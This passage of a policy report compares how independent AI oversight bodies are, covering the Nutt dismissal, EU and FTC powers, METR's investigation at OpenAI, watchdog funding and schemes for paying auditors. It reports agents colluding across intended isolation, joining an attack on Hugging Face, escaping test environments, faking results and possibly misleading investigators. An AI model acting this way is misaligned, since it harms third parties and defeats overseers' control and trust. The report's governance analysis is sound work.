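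The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which had invited Nutt, published his lecture in the last week of October. On 30 October the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, told him to resign. Johnson's letter, which the Media Awareness Project's *Home Secretary Sacks Chief Adviser for Saying Many Drugs Are Safer* reproduces in part, said "I cannot have public confusion between scientific advice and policy". He told the Commons that Nutt's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy", according to The Independent's *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*. The Conservative shadow home secretary, Chris Grayling, called the dismissal "the right one".

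The reported parts of the letter do not dispute Nutt's evidence. Johnson objected to an adviser arguing in public about policy, and he had a point. A minister may keep a drug illegal for reasons other than its medical harm, and the public may not know whether the chairman of an official council is speaking for the council or for himself. Nutt replied that advice and policy overlap, and that scientists can contribute much less if they may not join the debate where the two overlap. He could hardly have explained his ranking of drugs without implying that the law put some of them in the wrong class.

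Johnson's predecessor, Jacqui Smith, had already reprimanded Nutt for his remarks before Johnson dismissed him. The chemist Les King was the first council member to resign in response, saying that Johnson had denied Nutt his right to free speech, and a second member left the same day (The Times' *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking* (2009)). Corbyn (2009), in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*, counted 28 remaining members. Three more left after Johnson met the council in November, according to a press report on the campaign site Cannabis NI. In total, five of the 30 people who had served under Nutt resigned.

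In January 2010 Nutt founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, now called Drug Science, with several former members of the council. That November he, King and a colleague published a new ranking of drugs by total harm in Britain in The Lancet, with alcohol above heroin. His dismissal had not kept his findings from the public, but his new committee had no official role in advising ministers.

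### The principles of 2010

The UK Government responded to the row by publishing its *Principles of scientific advice to government* in March 2010. Under these principles, independent advisers may publish their research, speak to the media without going through the government, and make their advice public even when it seems to contradict policy. The advisory body decides when to publish, after discussing the date with the government, and ministers should not criticise or reject advice before publication. The Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009) had asked for the rules to become part of the Ministerial Code, which governs ministers' conduct.

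These protections are weakened by a clause saying that the government and its advisers "should not act to undermine mutual trust". Corbyn (2010) reported in *Don't undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told* that ministers had dropped a phrase from the draft about working together "to reach a shared position", but kept this clause despite protests from eminent academics. Johnson had dismissed Nutt because he had lost confidence in him, and a later minister could justify a dismissal by saying that the adviser had undermined trust. The principles offer a complaints procedure but do not limit a minister's power to dismiss advisers.

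The principles also exclude civil servants, so they do not protect the staff of the AI Security Institute, who test models under strict non-disclosure agreements. Outside members of Britain's Responsible AI Advisory Panel should be able to rely on the principles, which require the government to publicly acknowledge and regularly review any non-disclosure agreement with an independent adviser.

### What carries over to AI panels

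The FDA evidence suggests that AI panels should most closely examine ties to a single developer, especially shares and advisory posts. The proportion of members with ties also matters. Two members with ties on a committee of 14 rarely decide a vote, but all 13 people on Trump's science council have a financial interest in AI. The FDA gives industry representatives on its committees no vote, whereas the UN's scientific panel lets employees of Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta help write its conclusions.

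The finding about members with several ties probably does not apply to AI panels. A drug company's competitor may gain if the committee rejects the drug, so ties to both companies can give a member opposing incentives. AI developers compete too, but on many questions before an AI panel, such as whether to require outside testing, most of them want the same answer. An academic with grants from three developers may therefore have more reason to please the industry than one with a grant from a single developer.

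Drug committees vote on one product, using trial data the company had to provide to get approval, and the FDA then has to decide. AI panels often have no vote, little data and no decision to advise on. Members who write a joint report can influence it by dropping a topic or softening a sentence, and no voting record will show this. Even where AI panel members vote, there are too few votes to study. Pham-Kanter needed almost 16,000 votes to find a modest effect, and a study with 476 could neither confirm nor rule it out.

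A panel that writes reports can still check for bias before it publishes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda whose authors disclosed conflicts of interest, went through review at the think tank RAND. The reviewers received the disclosures before reading the paper, and RAND asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshops and scoring could have favoured the conflicted parties. This would not catch all bias, but it directs attention to the stage where influence on a report is most likely.

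Nutt's case applies more directly to AI panels, because it required neither company money nor a vote. The government used only one of the five channels of dependence, tenure, and Nutt still had a university post and published evidence when it dismissed him. Observers could judge the dispute because Johnson gave his reasons, whereas the White House gave none in public when it removed the director of the American testing centre in 2026. An AI adviser who has seen a developer's confidential test results would be in a weaker position than Nutt, since confidentiality rules would prevent the adviser from publishing those results after leaving.

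## Regulators and civil-society watchdogs compared

Regulators and watchdogs face versions of the conflict David Nutt faced between holding an official role and speaking freely. A regulator can force a developer to hand over documents, but it usually has to keep them secret and say little until the case is over. A watchdog has no official post to lose by speaking out, but it has no right to see what a developer wants to hide.

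### The European Commission's powers over developers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, through its AI Office. The AI Office can demand information from a developer. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, including members of the scientific panel. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the largest fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* adds that the higher figure applies. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million.

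Developers can legally refuse to show a model to the British institute, but they risk a fine if they refuse the Commission. Sources disagree on how early the Commission can step in. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, while the Commission official who spoke to Punto Informatico said the rules do not apply during testing. If the official is right, the Commission cannot insist on seeing an unreleased model, like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, until that model has affected the EU.

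The Commission also has few people for the work. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about a third as many as the British institute.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The Office sent safety questions to developers of the most advanced models, and it also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with it.

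Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems that the Office supervises, Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading reply. The same may not apply to model developers, because Mondaq describes requests to them as binding. The developers of advanced models replied anyway, and ECO reported in early November that the Office was still analysing their answers.

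By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model, restricted one or fined anybody. In the same four months, the British institute published its adverse findings on Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Commission is slower partly because its conclusions have legal consequences, so a company can challenge them in court.

The Commission at first refused to name the companies it had written to. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, later named OpenAI and Anthropic, and cash.ch quotes her as saying that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her remark is blunt for the head of an investigation, though it does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. If the Commission opens proceedings, the companies' lawyers can cite such remarks as evidence that it prejudged the case, so officials have good reason to say less.

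### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US has no equivalent of the AI Act, so its main federal inquiry relies on consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether AI developers broke the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, which carried a New York Times report. In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and content about their privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing matters because the FTC can punish a company for making false claims to customers. The FTC may be unable to act on a dangerous model if it has not yet hurt a consumer and its developer has made no false claim about it.

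The FTC does not depend on the developers for access or money, and it took its first steps before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, so it was not merely reacting to a scandal. It is much less independent of the president. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and her case went to the Supreme Court. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) counts the Slaughter ruling among decisions that put "new constraints on the independence and expertise of federal agencies". If that reading is right, a president can probably now remove commissioners whose policies he dislikes. Even before the ruling, a president could choose which commissioner served as chairman.

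The current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has aligned the agency with Trump's priorities, according to The Indian Express, though the agency has still pursued cases against Meta and Amazon. He also belongs to the president's Super Intelligence Force, so he helps shape the government's policy towards companies he may have to sue. That role could also give him early information about the policy. But in late September Trump wrote that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to", which suggests that he expects to decide when they act.

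A case against Anthropic alone would be little evidence of the FTC's independence, because the administration was already in a dispute with the company. The evidence would be much stronger if the inquiry led to a case against a developer on good terms with the White House. State attorneys general do not answer to the president, and in most states voters elect them. Eight of them sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law in October, Engadget reported.

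*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry also covers METR, a watchdog non-profit that tests frontier models. The FTC may only want to learn what METR knows about the developers. Even so, answering a legal demand takes staff time, and the demand could reach confidential material that developers gave METR voluntarily. Under METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers working on an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they discuss the model by codename. Developers may show outsiders less if they think a regulator could later obtain what they share.

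### Six days at OpenAI

METR's best-known investigation shows what a watchdog can learn when a developer invites it in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, on contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk also sits on the EU's scientific panel. The three published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

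This finding is adverse, since it names OpenAI's models and reports a serious failing, but it concerns the agents more than the company because OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions in advance. Most were about what the agents did and why, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. METR could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail without judging whether OpenAI had been negligent.

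OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts that it had selected. When METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided an overlapping set of 1,196. The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, and they had to ask OpenAI for any further data.

METR took no payment for the investigation, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's software. The records were too long for people to read in full, so the team had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Some of the agents under investigation had run on the same model. METR warned that the agents doing the analysis made errors, tended to judge the agents they were studying charitably, and might have misled it on purpose. A watchdog that needs a developer's product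 to examine that developer's failures depends on the developer in a way that a declaration of interests would not capture.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. The public version could include only thirty raw extracts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to OpenAI had more than a hundred. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response.

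METR also disclosed that it depends on good relationships with companies. It worried that a harsh process would discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its substantive conclusions. The disclosure makes the rest of the report more credible, but it also confirms that a watchdog may soften its language for much the same reason as a government testing institute.

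A LessWrong reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. METR has asked for something similar. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants outsiders to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and study the training data. By then, METR had documented 44 cases in which developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

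METR's earlier pilot had an extra weakness because participating companies could withdraw at any point for any reason, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies with the most to hide could therefore easily leave. Participants could also redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR marked a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. However, companies saw the draft only a week before publication and had no right to approve it.

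Some of the secrecy is avoidable. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers, tested Google's Gemini with prompts that Google could not read, and Google kept the model's weights hidden from AVERI. Special hardware let both sides approve the test program before the encrypted material went in, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI graded the results alone but gave them to Google confidentially, and nobody published a safety score. The method protects trade secrets well, which weakens one argument for withholding results, but it does not give an evaluator the right to publish them.

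### Working without access, and who pays

Civil-society watchdogs can publish whenever they like, but they have to work with what is already public or what somebody tells them. Corporate Europe Observatory did not need a developer's permission to count the standards committee's members on LinkedIn, and AI Now did not need New York City's permission to publish its shadow report.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures trends in AI, tracks the construction of data centres from public evidence such as satellite images and building permits, so no developer can delay or edit the results. This tracking can show how much computing power a company is adding, but not whether its next model is safe. Epoch AI also works with developers on research that needs access.

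Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. These total about $50 million since June 2022, excluding one grant with no stated amount. Coefficient Giving provided $47.8 million of this, or 96%, including $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. It could put most of Epoch AI's work at risk by not giving again. Because Coefficient Giving is worried about AI risk, any pressure from it would probably encourage research on dangers more than it would protect developers.

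Epoch AI also does paid work for companies, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its collaborators since 2024. It does not publish what each paid, but says it charges at least what industry consultants would, to avoid subsidising its partners. It gives weight to editorial control when choosing projects and promises to disclose sponsorship and data access. That promise matters because OpenAI's funding for FrontierMath was disclosed late. Epoch AI holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, so it has a small financial stake in the industry it measures.

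METR refuses money from AI companies and donations made or directed by frontier developers' employees, but it accepts large amounts of free computing from developers. Its donors include The Audacious Project, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and Britain's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR does not disclose the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell whether one donor dominates. Its government income gives it a mild reason not to criticise the British institute or the AI Office, but neither binds it when it writes about OpenAI.

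### What each kind of body gives up

| Body | How it gets access | Who pays | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British AI Security Institute | Developers agree | Government | Legal power, and some control over its remit |
| European AI Office | Legal demand, with fines | EU budget | Speed, and the freedom to comment on open cases |
| FTC | Subpoenas | Federal budget | Independence from the president, and any case outside its general consumer and competition laws |
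| METR | Developers invite it | Donors, two governmental bodies, free computing from developers | Control over non-public details in its reports |
| Epoch AI, when it tracks data centres | Public sources | Mostly one foundation | Sight of unreleased models |

No body in the table can both compel a developer to hand over evidence and publish it straight away, so convened panels are not uniquely compromised. The British institute's record on named models compares well with the regulators' so far, but a minister can change its remit. METR doesn't take direction from government on what to study, but it cannot rely on a public budget and could not have made OpenAI answer questions beyond the seven.

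The bodies can also make up for one another's weaknesses. A regulator could demand the parts of METR's private report that OpenAI kept out of the public version, and METR already advises the AI Office on how to assess the danger of losing control of AI. But the same few specialists serve as watchdog, contractor and panel member, so three bodies may agree because one person advised all of them.

### Separating payment from the choice of assessor

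The FTC inquiry became public a day after developers signed an accord on self-regulation at the White House on 29 September 2026, as Ruberry (2026) pointed out in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The Indian Express described the accord as a voluntary pledge to install safety systems against major risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical weapons. *Власти США пошли в наступление* (2026), the Moscow newspaper MK's summary of a report by The Decoder, states that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI promised independent outside audits and that the accord is not legally binding. The administration's 3 December meeting with the signatories, which dealt with dates for their auditors, fits that account.

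The FTC could give the accord some force. If a company falsely told customers that outsiders had audited its models, that might count as deception, and the FTC has brought deception cases over broken privacy promises. But Ferguson attended the White House meeting, and he would have to enforce promises that the president had invited the companies to make.

Kalkar and colleagues class the accord as self-regulation because developers still choose and pay their own assessors. They are equally wary of a separate promise Anthropic and OpenAI made in September to place outside evaluators inside the companies with employee-like privileges. Anthropic then arranged for the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. In October, Anthropic promised evaluators "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues found vague.

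When a developer chooses its own auditor, the auditor can have a financial reason to be lenient, even if the developer never asks for a favourable report. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year the developer renews a lenient auditor's annual contract with a probability of 90% and a strict auditor's with a probability of 50%. The lenient auditor can expect nine more contracts (0.9 ÷ 0.1) and the strict one only one (0.5 ÷ 0.5). At $2 million a contract, being strict costs the auditor an expected $16 million.

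Licensing would allow only approved firms to do this work. Several American states have taken steps in this direction, according to Kalkar and colleagues. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers but does not oblige any developer to use one. Connecticut is running a pilot with up to five verifiers. Illinois goes further and will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, by auditors who are "financially independent" of them. Read literally, that condition would exclude any auditor paid by the developer, so much depends on how the state interprets it. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by firms licensed through the Commerce Department.

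Supporters of licensed private verifiers argue that legislators understand the technology less well than developers do, that rules written in advance soon go out of date, and that competing verifiers could update their methods faster. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, objects that under most of these schemes the developer would still select and pay the verifier.

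The threat of losing a licence would help, but perhaps not enough. With the invented figures above, the licensing body would have to withdraw a lenient one-client auditor's licence in about 44% of years before leniency stopped paying (0.9 × 0.56 is about 0.5). The threat is stronger for an auditor with many clients, which would lose them all at once. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so few auditors could specialise in them and have many clients.

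The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each job, so that developers no longer choose their own. An auditor could then write a harsh report without losing its next contract, provided the clearinghouse ignored complaints about tone. However, the fees are opt-in. A developer that expected a bad report could decline to join, and only customers who knew about the scheme would be worried by its absence.

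Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory. Their proposed fund would charge each company according to the expected work, and a separate administrator would choose and pay the assessor. A company could object to an assessor's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications but could not choose the replacement. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. It would also keep money in reserve for repeat tests that neither the developer nor the original assessor could veto. Assessors could not sell the company advice on fixing the faults they found. The proposal partly concerns the authors' own organisations, which evaluate AI or promote its evaluation, but they modelled it on existing systems.

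A law can make an industry pay for its own scrutiny. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board polices American auditors using compulsory fees from listed companies and stockbrokers, and drug companies have paid fees towards FDA reviews since 1992. The payers keep some influence, however, because Congress renews the drug fees every five years after the FDA has negotiated with the industry. Voluntary funding can leave a watchdog dependent on the company it reviews. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, was funded with an initial $130 million that Meta put into an irrevocable trust. Meta could not take the money back, but the board still relies on Meta to top it up.

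Each plan to free assessors from developers needs someone to appoint the administrator, which may bring back dependence on a government. In 2026 the White House had the Commerce Department's testing centre stop publishing its assessments, and the FRONTIER AI Act would have the same department license verifiers. The Federation of American Scientists wants direct government oversight of the auditors but warns of growing partisan influence on federal agencies. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body that approves assessors could sit outside government, as the private accreditor of American engineering degrees does. This would protect the body from ministers and presidents, but it would need a law to make its decisions binding.

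An independent assessor may also be asked the wrong question. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of catastrophe, defined as at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. An honest assessor could find that a chatbot regularly gives dangerous medical advice and still have nothing to report under that test. Under Kalkar and colleagues' own plan, the full findings would go to the company and the approving body, and the public would get only a short statement of the overall result and its limits.

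LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance, which works without a government-run assignment system. The developer would still choose and pay the insurer, but an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money, while a lenient auditor mostly risks its reputation. This is an improvement for accidents of moderate size, but it works less well for disasters that exceed the policy. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion, a disaster would cost $100 billion, and a $5 million precaution would cut its probability by one in a thousand. The precaution would save the insurer $1 million on average and society $100 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it. Insurers would also have little reason to publish their assessments, which competitors could use to price the same developer's policy.
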